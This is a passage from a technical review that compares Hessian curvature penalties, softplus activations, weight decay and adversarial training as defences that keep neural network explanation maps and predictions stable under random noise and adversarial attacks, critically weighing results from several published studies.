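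More weight decay made the maps more stable when there was no Hessian penalty, but strong weight decay made them less stable when the penalty was 10⁻⁵ or more. At ζ = 10⁻⁴, the PCC fell from 0.90 at λ = 0 to 0.75 at λ = 0.01, even though the Hessian norm also fell, from 3.2 to 1.3. This again fits the idea that strong weight decay shrinks the gradient and so leaves relative curvature high.

Dombrowski and colleagues concluded that combining their methods gives the most benefit. The PCC values in the table do not support this, since the highest come from networks with little or no weight decay. The conclusion makes more sense when accuracy is also considered, because every network they trained without weight decay stayed below 86.5 per cent, while the best network with λ = 0.0005 reached 89.0 per cent.

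Combining the three methods raised the PCC from 0.32, for a ReLU network with no weight decay or penalty, to 0.73, for a softplus network with β = 10, λ = 0.0005 and ζ = 10⁻⁶. How much each method adds depends on the order in which they are introduced. If weight decay comes first, it raises the PCC from 0.32 to 0.45, softplus then raises it to 0.49, and the penalty raises it to 0.73. If softplus comes first, it raises the PCC to 0.34, and the penalty then raises it to 0.73. Adding weight decay last leaves the PCC unchanged but raises accuracy from 85.7 to 88.2 per cent.

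Dombrowski and colleagues also compared these two networks using other explanation maps. Gradient × Input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the input image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the activations. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a relevance score among the neurons of each earlier layer according to fixed rules.

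| Explanation method | PCC, ReLU network | PCC, combined methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

All five methods became more stable, including those that are not plain gradients. This comparison changes three things at once, so it does not isolate the penalty's effect. But in separate plots, Dombrowski and colleagues varied only ζ, holding λ at 0.0005 and β at 10, and reported that stability improved for every method.

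### What the stability costs in accuracy

A moderate penalty had little effect on accuracy. With β = 10 and no weight decay, raising ζ to 10⁻⁵ increased the PCC from 0.34 to 0.84 while accuracy stayed at 85.6 per cent. Progressively stronger penalties reduced accuracy to 84.1, 82.4 and 80.1 per cent.

With weight decay at λ = 0.0005, the value that gave the best accuracy without the Hessian penalty, a penalty of ζ = 10⁻⁶ raised the PCC by 0.24 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. A penalty of 10⁻⁵ raised the PCC by 0.34 and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the strongest penalty raised it by 0.41 and lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. Increasing weight decay from λ = 0.0005 to 0.005 raised the PCC by only 0.15 and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

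An engineer who needs a certain accuracy can compare the most stable networks that reach it. The best results over all values of λ and β, including ReLU, were as follows:

| Minimum accuracy (%) | Best PCC without the penalty | Best PCC with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 86 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 85 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

This comparison favours the networks trained with the Hessian penalty, because it picks the best networks by their results on the test images, and there were 120 with the penalty against 25 without. The grid also jumps tenfold from λ = 0.0005 to λ = 0.005, so a better-chosen λ might narrow the gap, though it probably would not close it. At β = 10, weight decay alone never gave a PCC above 0.66, while adding ζ = 10⁻⁶ at λ = 0.0005 gave 0.73 with an accuracy of 88.2 per cent.

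### How far the numbers can be trusted

Dombrowski and colleagues list one result for each setting and mention no repeated runs. The spreads they give for PCC appear to describe differences between test images, so they don't indicate how much the results would vary if the same network were trained again. Some results suggest that this variation can be large:

| λ | β | ζ | Accuracy (%) | Weight norm | Hessian norm |
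|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 84.51 | 28.84 | 39.06 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ | 81.90 | 12.05 | 9.28 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 85.46 | 28.07 | 15.20 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 80.44 | 3.48 | 5.42 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 64.43 | 3.37 | 7.11 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 79.77 | 3.46 | 4.06 |

The weakest penalty halves the weight norm and lowers accuracy by 16 points, while one ten times as strong barely changes the norm and lowers accuracy by less than one point, which is hard to explain. Differences in training length may partly explain it. Dombrowski and colleagues aimed for similar accuracy across networks and set only an upper limit on training length, so some runs may have ended earlier. At λ = 0.01 and β = 1, the results for ζ = 0 and ζ = 10⁻⁷ also agree in every figure, which would be very unlikely for two separately trained networks.

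Small differences, such as the 3 per cent fall in the weight norm at λ = 0.0005 and ζ = 10⁻⁷ and the 0.12-point gain in accuracy at the same setting, could therefore be due to chance. The main contrast is much less likely to be. At equal weight norms, the penalised network had a PCC at least 0.23 higher for all four values of β, and at β = 10 the PCC rose steadily with ζ over most of the range.

The results come from one dataset and one small architecture without batch normalisation. Matching by weight norm would be a weaker test in a network with batch normalisation.

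The type of noise also matters. Dombrowski and colleagues obtained similar results with Laplace noise, which has the same bell-like spread but more large values. The penalty and softplus helped less with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. At the lowest level, this noise changes only about three pixels, but it changes each of them a lot. A penalty on curvature at the training images may protect less against such large changes.

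PCC is an incomplete measure because it does not measure whether the highest-scoring pixels stay the same. Chen and colleagues show two altered maps of the same image. The map closer to the original by a standard distance measure kept only 36 per cent of the 50 highest-scoring pixels, while the more distant map kept 92 per cent. This example uses distance rather than PCC, but a map with a high PCC could also lose many of the highest-scoring pixels.

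Chen and colleagues also come closest to repeating the comparison between the two penalties. They trained some networks with weight decay and others with an estimated Hessian penalty, and tested both against deliberate attacks on the explanation. Testing with random noise favours the Hessian penalty most, because the Hessian norm directly measures the effect of weak noise but only sets an upper limit on the effect of an attack.

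## Does the protection of explanations hold against deliberate attacks?

Hessian penalties can make explanation maps harder to manipulate deliberately, but the benefit was smaller and less consistent in tests published between 2020 and 2022 than in the random-noise experiment in the last section. Only one of these tests, by Chen and colleagues, compared the penalty directly with weight decay. The penalty protected explanations better than weight decay on image and brain-network data but worse on tabular data, and differences between the neural networks used may explain much of this variation.

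### How an attack on an explanation works

An untargeted attack moves the explanation map as far as possible from the original without changing the predicted class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a map t and looks for a small input change δ that minimises ‖h(x + δ) − t‖, the distance between t and the map of the changed input.

The search works like PGD, except that each step brings the map closer to the target instead of raising the loss. If the attacker minimises half the squared distance between the map h and the target t, the best direction is −H(h − t), where H is the input Hessian. Suppose H has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), h is (1, 0) and t is (0, 1). Then H(h − t) is (2, 0), so the attacker lowers the first input value. Lowering it by 0.1 changes the map to (0.7, −0.1) and cuts its distance from the target from 1.41 to 1.30.

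Random noise is an easier test because it rarely points in the direction that changes the map most. For a CIFAR-10 image, the best small change moves the map between 1 and 55 times as far as typical noise of the same length. The factor is 1 if the curvature is equally strong in every direction, 5.5 if it is spread evenly over 100 directions, and 55 if it all lies in one direction.

A failed attack does not prove that an explanation map is stable. If the Hessian is very small at the original input, the attacker gets little guidance, even when the curvature is high nearby. A penalty at the training inputs could cause this, which would be a form of gradient masking. Chen and colleagues reported no sign of masking in their experiments.

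### Tests on images

In 2020, *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* tested a method that penalises the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, using a ResNet-20 and 500 CIFAR-10 images. One attack lowered the explanation scores of the 20 highest-scoring pixels, and another moved the explanation map towards a target while keeping the class scores similar. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16. The penalty made the maps more stable than ordinary training did on nearly all of the four similarity measures, and it matched or sometimes beat adversarial training. A method that trains directly for stable Integrated Gradients gave the best protection, but it took much longer to train and greatly reduced accuracy. The comparison did not include weight decay.

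The same work showed that an attack on one kind of map can damage another. In tests on 200 ImageNet photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks on the gradient map left an average of about 24 per cent of its 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. On the same altered images, the figure was about 34 per cent for Integrated Gradients and about 47 per cent for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. An attack aimed at SmoothGrad itself might do more damage.

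*Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2022) tested Dombrowski and colleagues' penalty on larger networks, all using softplus activations with β = 3. The attacker ran PGD for 100 steps to make each explanation map resemble a frame around the edge of the image. On a ResNet-18, each pixel could change by at most 2 out of 255.

An insertion score measures whether a map still identifies the pixels that the network uses. It is computed by starting with a blank image, restoring the original pixels in order of their score on the map, and averaging the probability of the correct class along the way. To measure the damage from an attack, the experimenters used the pixel order from the attacked map. The table gives insertion scores for gradient maps, in per cent. "Gradient difference" is a penalty on the distance between the gradients at an image and a random point nearby,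 and "alignment" adds a penalty on the angle between them.

| Data | Training | Accuracy (%) | Cosine similarity under noise | Insertion, original map | Insertion, attacked map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.0 | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian penalty | 93.3 | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient difference | 93.3 | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Alignment | 93.0 | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
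| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 79.0 | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | Hessian penalty | 78.9 | 0.830 | 42.4 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | Gradient difference | 78.0 | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | Alignment | 78.0 | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the Hessian penalty raised the score of the attacked maps by 6.6 points. Most of this gain came from better maps in general, because the score of the original maps rose by 5.8 points. The loss caused by the attack shrank only from 9.1 to 8.3 points. The penalty did much more against random noise, where it roughly halved the gap between the cosine similarity and 1.

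This may understate how well the penalty can resist attacks. Among the settings that lowered accuracy by at most one point, the experimenters chose the one with the most stable maps under random noise. A different penalty strength might have resisted the attack better. The experimenters did not test weight decay for comparison.

### Does the penalty only make the map smaller?

As explained earlier, shrinking the gradients lowers the Hessian norm without making their pattern more stable. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* adds that only the pattern matters in practice, because viewers see a normalised map and attackers usually normalise the map before comparing it with their target.

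The proposed alternative is the cosine distance (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. For a small input change of length ε, this distance is at most about

ε‖H‖ / ‖∇g‖

where ∇g is the score's gradient at the changed input. This is essentially relative curvature multiplied by the length of the change, so rescaling the output does not affect it. The bound is loose for small angles. When the ratio is 0.2, the gradient can turn by about 0.2 radians, which is a cosine distance of only 0.01.

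Penalising the angle alone during training is not enough either. A gradient could keep its direction throughout a small neighbourhood while shrinking towards zero, then reverse just outside that neighbourhood. When the angle penalty was very strong, some networks produced maps that highlighted edges whatever the image showed. Those maps were very stable but had low insertion scores, so they no longer explained the prediction. The alignment method therefore penalises both the angle and the distance between the gradients.

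Normalisation explains only part of the method's advantage. On CIFAR-10, replacing the Hessian penalty with the gradient difference raised the attacked insertion score by 5.0 points, and adding the angle raised it by another 5.6. The gradient difference depends on scale, as the Hessian norm does, but it compares gradients at points a finite distance apart. About half of the improvement may therefore come from measuring curvature away from the training image.

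The Hessian penalty did more than shrink the gradients in these experiments. Cosine similarity, which does not depend on scale, rose from 0.724 to 0.864 on CIFAR-10, just as PCC rose in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments.

### Weight decay against the Hessian penalty

Chen and colleagues tested weight decay, softplus and Hessian penalties as separate defences on seven datasets. Adult, Bank and COMPAS are tables with 28, 18 and 16 input features. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain images, while ADHD and BP contain brain networks with 116 and 82 nodes.

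The main attack is meant to reverse the ranking of features. It adds up the gaps between the scores of the top k features and those of all the others, then changes the input to make the total as small as possible. On the tabular data, the attacker took up to 1,000 steps of length 0.001. Precision at k measures the percentage of the top k features that remain in the top k after the attack. For the results below, k was 8 on the tabular data and 50 elsewhere, although an appendix gives 100 for CIFAR-10.

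| Data | No defence | Weight decay | Softplus | Estimated Hessian penalty | Exact Hessian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 91.7 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 82.4 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 87.7 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 59.1 | 62.9 | 85.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 77.1 | – |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 58.2 | – |
| BP | 69.4 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | – |

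The estimated penalty beat weight decay by 26 points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR-10, 11 on ADHD and 6 on BP. It lost by 4 to 5 points on the three tabular datasets, and the exact penalty also lost on all three. A second attack, which maximised the squared distance between the maps, produced the same winner on every dataset.

The differences on the tabular datasets are small in practice, since 5 points is only 0.4 of a feature out of eight. Precision on these datasets would also be high by chance. On COMPAS, two random sets of eight features would overlap by 50 per cent on average, compared with about 6 per cent for two random sets of 50 pixels from an MNIST image.

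#### Tuning and training

Chen and colleagues used the same selection rule for each defence. Among the networks that separated the classes nearly as well as the undefended one on validation data, they kept the one with the highest precision at k. But they tried five coefficients for weight decay and up to 30 combinations of six strengths and five step sizes for the estimated penalty, which gave them more chances to find a good setting for the penalty. On BP, the penalised network also separated the classes slightly less well than the one trained with weight decay, with an AUC of 0.658 against 0.674 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance).

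The order on the tables depended on how training started. When Chen's group took trained, undefended networks and retrained them for at most ten passes through the data, the estimated penalty came out ahead:

| Data | Weight decay, from scratch | Weight decay, retrained | Estimated penalty, from scratch | Estimated penalty, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91.7 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 82.4 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 85.2 |
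| COMPAS | 87.7 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 85.1 |

Ten passes may be too few for weight decay to shrink the weights much. Neither method is clearly better on tabular data. If we compare each method's better result, the penalty is slightly ahead on Adult and 3 points ahead on Bank, while weight decay is 3 points ahead on COMPAS.

The result also depended on the explanation method. With Integrated Gradients, weight decay did better than the Hessian penalty on both brain datasets (57.2 versus 54.7 on ADHD, and 63.9 versus 58.5 on BP). On MNIST, the penalty did better with all three explanation methods tested.

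#### Differences between the networks

The networks for the tables had one hidden layer with leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. The score z is then linear between kinks, just as in an ordinary ReLU network. A sigmoid function turns z into a probability p, and Chen and colleagues penalised the Hessian of p. Between kinks, its norm is

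p(1 − p)·|1 − 2p|·‖∇z‖²

This formula has no term for the kinks. Training can lower the exact penalty by making the score less steep or the prediction more confident, but neither change keeps the features in the same order when an input crosses a kink. The estimated penalty largely misses the kinks too, because it compares two points very close together. The poor results on the tables are therefore weak evidence against Dombrowski and colleagues' penalty, which acts on the score of a softplus network. Softplus on its own smooths the kinks, and it had the best score of the five options on all three tables.

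The attack has a similar limitation on these networks. Between kinks, its best direction is along the gradient of z, and moving that way changes the size of the map but not the ranking of the features. Unless the attacker substitutes a smooth activation, the ranking changes only when the search happens to cross a kink.

Weight decay changed precision by no more than 2.3 points on any of the other four datasets, where the networks cancelled part of its effect. For MNIST and the brain data, the network used the cosine similarity of two inputs' internal representations to decide whether they belonged to the same class. Shrinking the last layer, including its biases, leaves this similarity unchanged. For CIFAR-10, the group retrained a ResNet-18, a design that normally includes batch normalisation, for at most ten passes.

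The comparison shows that the penalty can protect explanations where weight decay barely helps, but not that it beats weight decay in a network whose function depends directly on the size of its weights. The undefended baseline had no weight decay, and Chen's group tested the defences one at a time, so their results do not show whether the penalty adds anything to well-tuned weight decay.

### Does the ranking matter more than the curvature?

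Because users look mainly at the top features, Chen and colleagues propose ranking thickness as a better goal than a small Hessian norm. It is the probability that one feature stays ahead of another along the line from the original input to a changed one. Since this probability is hard to optimise, they work with the average gap between the two features' scores along that line. To a first approximation, for input changes of length up to ε, the average gap is at least

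(hᵢ − hⱼ) − (ε/2)·‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

Here hᵢ is the score of feature i and Hᵢ is row i of the Hessian. The factor of one half appears because the change in the gap grows steadily along the line.

By the same approximation, an attacker needs to change the input by a length of (hᵢ − hⱼ)/‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ to reverse the order of the two scores. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.45 and the rows differ by a vector of length 2, a change of length 0.025 is enough. Doubling the gap between the scores or halving the difference between the rows doubles the required length. A penalty on the Hessian norm does not widen the gap.

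The experiments partly support this argument. On COMPAS, thickness was a much better predictor than the Hessian norm of how many steps an attacker needed to reverse the first pair of features. On ADHD, the group's own method, R2ET, which rewards wide gaps as well as penalising the Hessian norm, reached a precision of 71.6 per cent, against 58.2 per cent for the estimated penalty alone. On Bank, rewarding gaps without a Hessian penalty gave 100 per cent.

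Curvature is the other half of the ratio, so controlling it could still help. Adding the Hessian penalty to the gap reward improved precision on five of the seven datasets, including rises from 60.7 to 71.6 on ADHD and from 67.3 to 75.0 on CIFAR-10. It lowered precision on Adult and Bank, where the penalty could not detect the kinks. In a variant that compared fewer pairs of features, the penalty helped on only three datasets.

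Lowering curvature was sometimes enough on its own to protect explanations. On MNIST, the estimated penalty reached 85.2 per cent without a reward for gaps, almost the same as R2ET's 85.7. The penalty also raised thickness from 0.9725 to 0.9948, while weight decay reached only 0.9732. On COMPAS, softplus had the highest precision of any method. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods which only smooth curvature perform inconsistently and usually badly, but this is too harsh for softplus on tabular data and for the estimated penalty on images.

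Wider gaps can also be misleading, because multiplying the output by a constant widens every gap without making any ranking harder to reverse. The ratio of gap to curvature avoids this problem. When the group retrained networks to maximise such a ratio, training was unstable, but precision reached 93.1 per cent on Adult, 100 on Bank and 87.1 on COMPAS. These results were better than those of weight decay and both Hessian penalties under the same retraining. This suggests that controlling gaps and curvature together is more promising than controlling only one.

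### Adversarial training as an alternative

Early comparisons with adversarial training gave conflicting results. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* found adversarial training roughly as good as the eigenvalue penalty for protecting maps. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adversarial training reached a precision of 56.0 per cent on MNIST and 61.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, below the undefended networks and far below the estimated Hessian penalty. However, to save time, they trained against a single-step attack, which they acknowledge gives unstable results.

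*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. Adversarial training concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable against Gaussian noise in the images. On CIFAR-10 it also lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent, a much larger loss than a moderate Hessian penalty caused in the experiments above.

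Adversarial training worsened relative output stability, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the class scores. Lower is better, and for gradient maps the ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST. The ratio can rise even when the maps change less. For example, if training halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the scores to a third, the ratio rises by half.

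Bhusal and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a Gaussian blur to the network's internal signals after its first block. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 13.12 to 11.77 with little change in accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it fell only from 2.55 to 2.54. They tested stability under Gaussian noise, which is easier to withstand than an optimised attack, so their results are not directly comparable with the precision scores of Chen's group.

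## Does either penalty stop attacks that change the prediction?

A network trained with a curvature penalty can classify about 40 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an ordinary network classifies none correctly. Adversarial training does somewhat better than the penalty. Weight decay at its usual strength gives no such protection by itself, but it improves networks that already use adversarial training, mainly by helping their robustness carry over to new images. The researchers who tested curvature penalties on predictions did not compare them with weight decay, so the evidence on the two penalties comes from separate experiments.

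### CURE and adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested CURE, which penalises the change in the loss gradient over a finite step, against 20-step PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255. They compared their results with those Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training.

| Network | Training | Accuracy, original images (%) | Accuracy, attacked images (%) |
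|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2 | 36.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet | CURE | 83.1 | 41.4 |
| WideResNet | Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |

On the smaller network, CURE was 7.4 points less accurate than adversarial training on attacked images and 1.8 points more accurate on original ones. On the larger network, it was about 4 points less accurate on both. Another team had trained the adversarially trained networks from scratch, so differences in training could partly explain a gap of a few points.

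The results on SVHN, the house-number dataset, were similar. Under 10 steps of PGD with changes of up to 12, CURE raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.9 to 28.4 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for adversarial training. Accuracy on the original images fell from 96.3 to 91.1 per cent with CURE and to 93 per cent with adversarial training.

CURE reduced accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images by 12 to 14 points. Dombrowski and colleagues' penalty made explanation maps much more stable under noise and reduced accuracy by about one point. The two methods penalise different Hessians and their tests differ in difficulty, but an engineer should not expect a penalty that stabilises explanations with little loss of accuracy to also protect predictions.

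Several observations suggest that lower curvature caused CURE's protection. As the ResNet-18 trained, the curvature of its loss fell while its accuracy on attacked images rose. Its Hessian eigenvalues ended up very similar to those of a network fine-tuned on adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared CURE with one-step adversarial training, which lowers the loss one step away from the image. Earlier work had found that method ineffective against stronger attacks, but CURE protected the network by keeping the gradient constant over such a step.

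They concluded that reduced curvature is a cause of the robustness that adversarial training produces, rather than a by-product. The experiment shows that penalising changes in the gradient is enough to produce much of that robustness, but it cannot show that nothing else contributed, because training with the penalty can also change the size of the gradient, the loss margin and the weights.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not report weight norms or vary weight decay, so they did not test the role of the weights. A useful control would have been to fine-tune the same network for 20 passes with stronger weight decay and no curvature penalty. Weight norms alone would have been less informative, because a ResNet-18 normally uses batch normalisation, which cancels the direct effect of weight size in most layers.

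### Checks for gradient masking

To check for gradient masking, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first gave the attacker more steps. The WideResNet's accuracy fell only from 41.4 per cent with 20 steps to 41.1 per cent with 40, and stayed there with 100.

They then used SPSA, an attack that does not need the network's gradients. It estimates which way to change the image by comparing the network's output at random points nearby. If CURE only hid harmful inputs from gradient-based attacks, SPSA should have found many that PGD had missed. Accuracy was 44.5 per cent under SPSA, higher than under PGD, so SPSA was the weaker attack overall. It found a clearly more harmful change than PGD for only a few of the 1,000 images compared.

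These checks make severe gradient masking unlikely but do not rule out a milder form, because the PGD runs all followed the same kind of gradient and SPSA estimates a direction among 3,072 pixel values from noisy comparisons. The AutoAttack ensemble, which did not appear until 2020, counts an image as robust only if every attack fails, so its scores are usually lower than those from PGD alone. CURE's 41.4 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with an AutoAttack score.

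### Does curvature matter beyond the gradient?

Weight decay can shrink the gradient of a network's function, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' VGG16 network. If a small gradient were enough to resist attacks, weight decay might replace a curvature penalty. Mustafa and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared a penalty on the gradient alone with one on both the gradient and the Hessian.

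Their method follows from a lower limit on the change that an attacker needs. Let m be the correct class's score minus another class's score, and let K be the largest curvature of m anywhere within a distance R of the image. An attack that moves the image by no more than R can succeed only if its length is at least

m / (‖∇m‖ + RK/2)

The limit is most informative when R equals this expression. It then has the same form as the lower bound in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' theorem, with m in place of the loss margin, but it needs no quadratic approximation because K covers the whole region. In training, however, Mustafa and colleagues measured curvature only at the image and assumed it was about the same nearby.

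The experiments used small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and attacked with PGD, using 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The attack was run with two objectives, and the reported accuracy is the lower of the two results. On MNIST, all the defences worked well up to an attack size of 4. Beyond that, the network with the Hessian penalty was more accurate than the one with only the gradient penalty and the adversarially trained one. On Fashion-MNIST, the Hessian penalty again beat the gradient penalty, but adversarial training was better than both up to size 4.

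This suggests that lowering curvature protects predictions in a way that smaller gradients alone do not. The evidence is limited because the combined penalty had two strengths to tune and the gradient penalty had only one. The datasets are also much easier than CIFAR-10. Mustafa and colleagues did not report weight norms or vary weight decay, so a well-chosen λ might have closed part of the gap.

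### How weight decay could protect a prediction

Shrinking the weights does not by itself protect a prediction, as the logistic regression example in an earlier section showed. The same is true of a ReLU network with no biases or batch normalisation. Multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies every class score by c^L, where L is the number of layers, so every adversarial example still works. Weight decay can protect predictions only if it leads training to a function that differs by more than this scaling.

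Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, explained how this can happen in logistic regression. The score of the correct class equals the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, times the distance d from the image to the decision boundary, with d negative if the image is on the wrong side. The loss is

ln(1 + e^(−‖w‖d))

The length of the weight vector determines how strongly each training image influences the boundary. Suppose two correctly classified images lie 0.5 and 3 from the boundary. With ‖w‖ = 10, the nearer image has about 70 billion times as much influence, so the few hardest images determine the boundary. With ‖w‖ = 0.1, it has only 1.15 times as much, so all the images count almost equally and the boundary depends mainly on the average image of each class.

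Adversarial training instead changes d, the distance from the image to the boundary. If the attacker can move each image by ε, the loss uses d − ε in place of d. With ε = 1, an image 0.5 from the boundary counts as misclassified. Galloway and colleagues preferred weight decay because too much of it only makes the model fit the data less closely. Adversarial training can become unstable when ε is so large that attacked images resemble the other class.

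They tested both methods on images of the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range. It took a single step, which is enough to find the worst change for a linear model.

| Training | Error, original images (%) | Error, attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier published baseline | 1.6 | 99 |
| Weight decay, random start | about 4 | 64 |
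| Weight decay, starting from the difference between the average images | 4 | 59 |
| Adversarial training | about 4 | 29 |

Weight decay clearly helped, but adversarial training more than halved the remaining error. A very strong penalty on the absolute values of the weights lowered the error to 25 per cent, though Galloway and colleagues warned against judging a defence by a single score. In another test, an attacker who altered about 20 well-chosen pixels defeated the adversarially trained model, while the model with weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. They prefer weight decay because of its performance across different kinds of attack.

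The CIFAR-10 experiment tested weight decay only in combination with adversarial training. It compared two copies of a small four-layer network, both trained adversarially but only one with weight decay, at λ = 0.001. For pixel changes (ε) below 16, weight decay usually raised accuracy on attacked images by 3 to 6 points, with a maximum of 6.8 points at ε = 5. Above 16, the copy without weight decay did better, but both had low accuracy.

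Galloway and colleagues also compared the small network that used weight decay with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The small network was less accurate until the attacker could change each pixel by more than 40. It was more accurate when Galloway's group randomly swapped 26 per cent of the pixel values, scoring 63.1 per cent against 31.7. However, it had 0.4 per cent as many parameters and a different design, so the advantage cannot be attributed to weight decay.

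### Weight decay without adversarial training

Later results do not support weight decay as a replacement for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained VGG networks, an older design for image classification, with and without adversarial training. Their usual weight decay coefficient was 0.0005. These are the error rates of a VGG-19 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8:

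| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original test images (%) | 10.45 | 26.34 |
| Attacked training images (%) | 100 | 0.02 |
| Attacked test images (%) | 100 | 58.92 |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, including the ones it had trained on. Weight decay at the usual strength therefore gave no measurable protection against this attack. Much stronger weight decay might give some, but it would probably lower accuracy on the original images, as it did in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments.

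The adversarially trained network classified almost all the attacked training images correctly but only about 41 per cent of the attacked test images. Robust overfitting is the loss of robustness on new images during later training, and it is the main reason to combine weight decay with adversarial training.

### Weight decay within adversarial training

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, found a trade-off in using ordinary weight decay to reduce robust overfitting. With a small λ, accuracy on attacked validation images began to fall late in training. A large λ prevented this, but the network then fitted even the training images poorly.

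They proposed changing λ at every step:

λₜ = c · ‖∇L‖ / ‖w‖

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and c is a constant the engineer chooses. The pull of weight decay has size λₜ‖w‖, so it is always the same fraction of the pull from the loss. With c = 0.022, a gradient norm of 0.1 and a weight norm of 10, λₜ is 0.00022. If the weight norm halves while the gradient stays the same, λₜ doubles. The method also smooths λₜ over successive steps and adds almost no computation.

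Ghiasi and colleagues used seven-step PGD for adversarial training. They tuned ordinary weight decay for each of six datasets, trying up to twice as many settings as they tried for their own method. They then tested the best network of each kind with AutoAttack at ε = 8.

| Data | Weight norm, fixed λ | Weight norm, adaptive λ | AutoAttack accuracy, fixed λ (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, adaptive λ (%) |
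|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.58 | 7.11 | 45.19 | 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.32 | 13.41 | 22.53 | 27.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.62 | 15.01 | 16.73 | 19.74 |
| SVHN | 102.11 | 5.39 | 44.16 | 47.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.39 | 9.05 | 78.73 | 79.24 |
| Flowers | 19.94 | 13.87 | 32.35 | 39.22 |

The adaptive method gave smaller weights and better robustness on every dataset. It also raised accuracy on the original images for every dataset except Flowers, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

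Smaller weights accompany greater robustness in these results, but the size of the gain does not follow the size of the reduction. On SVHN, the weight norm fell by a factor of 19 and accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while on Flowers the norm fell by a factor of only 1.4 and accuracy rose by 6.9 points. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ in many ways.

The networks were WideResNets and ResNet-18s, which normally use batch normalisation. The adaptive method might therefore help mainly by changing the effective learning rate, as Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary weight decay.

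The training losses on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Ghiasi and colleagues calculated the ordinary objective, which is the classification loss plus the weight penalty at the best fixed λ, and got 0.58 for the network trained with fixed λ and 0.08 for the one trained with adaptive λ. Based on the weight norms, the penalty makes up about 0.56 of the first total and 0.02 of the second, so training with fixed λ left the weights much larger than was best for its own objective. The classification loss was about 0.02 with fixed λ and 0.06 with adaptive λ, so the adaptive-λ network, which was more robust, fitted its attacked training images slightly less closely.

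These results also matter for testing whether a curvature penalty adds anything to weight decay. Better weight decay alone raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.8 points, slightly more than the gap between CURE and adversarial training on a WideResNet. The attacks differed, but an effect this large shows that comparing defences can be misleading unless researchers tune weight decay carefully for each one.

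### Larger weights in robust networks

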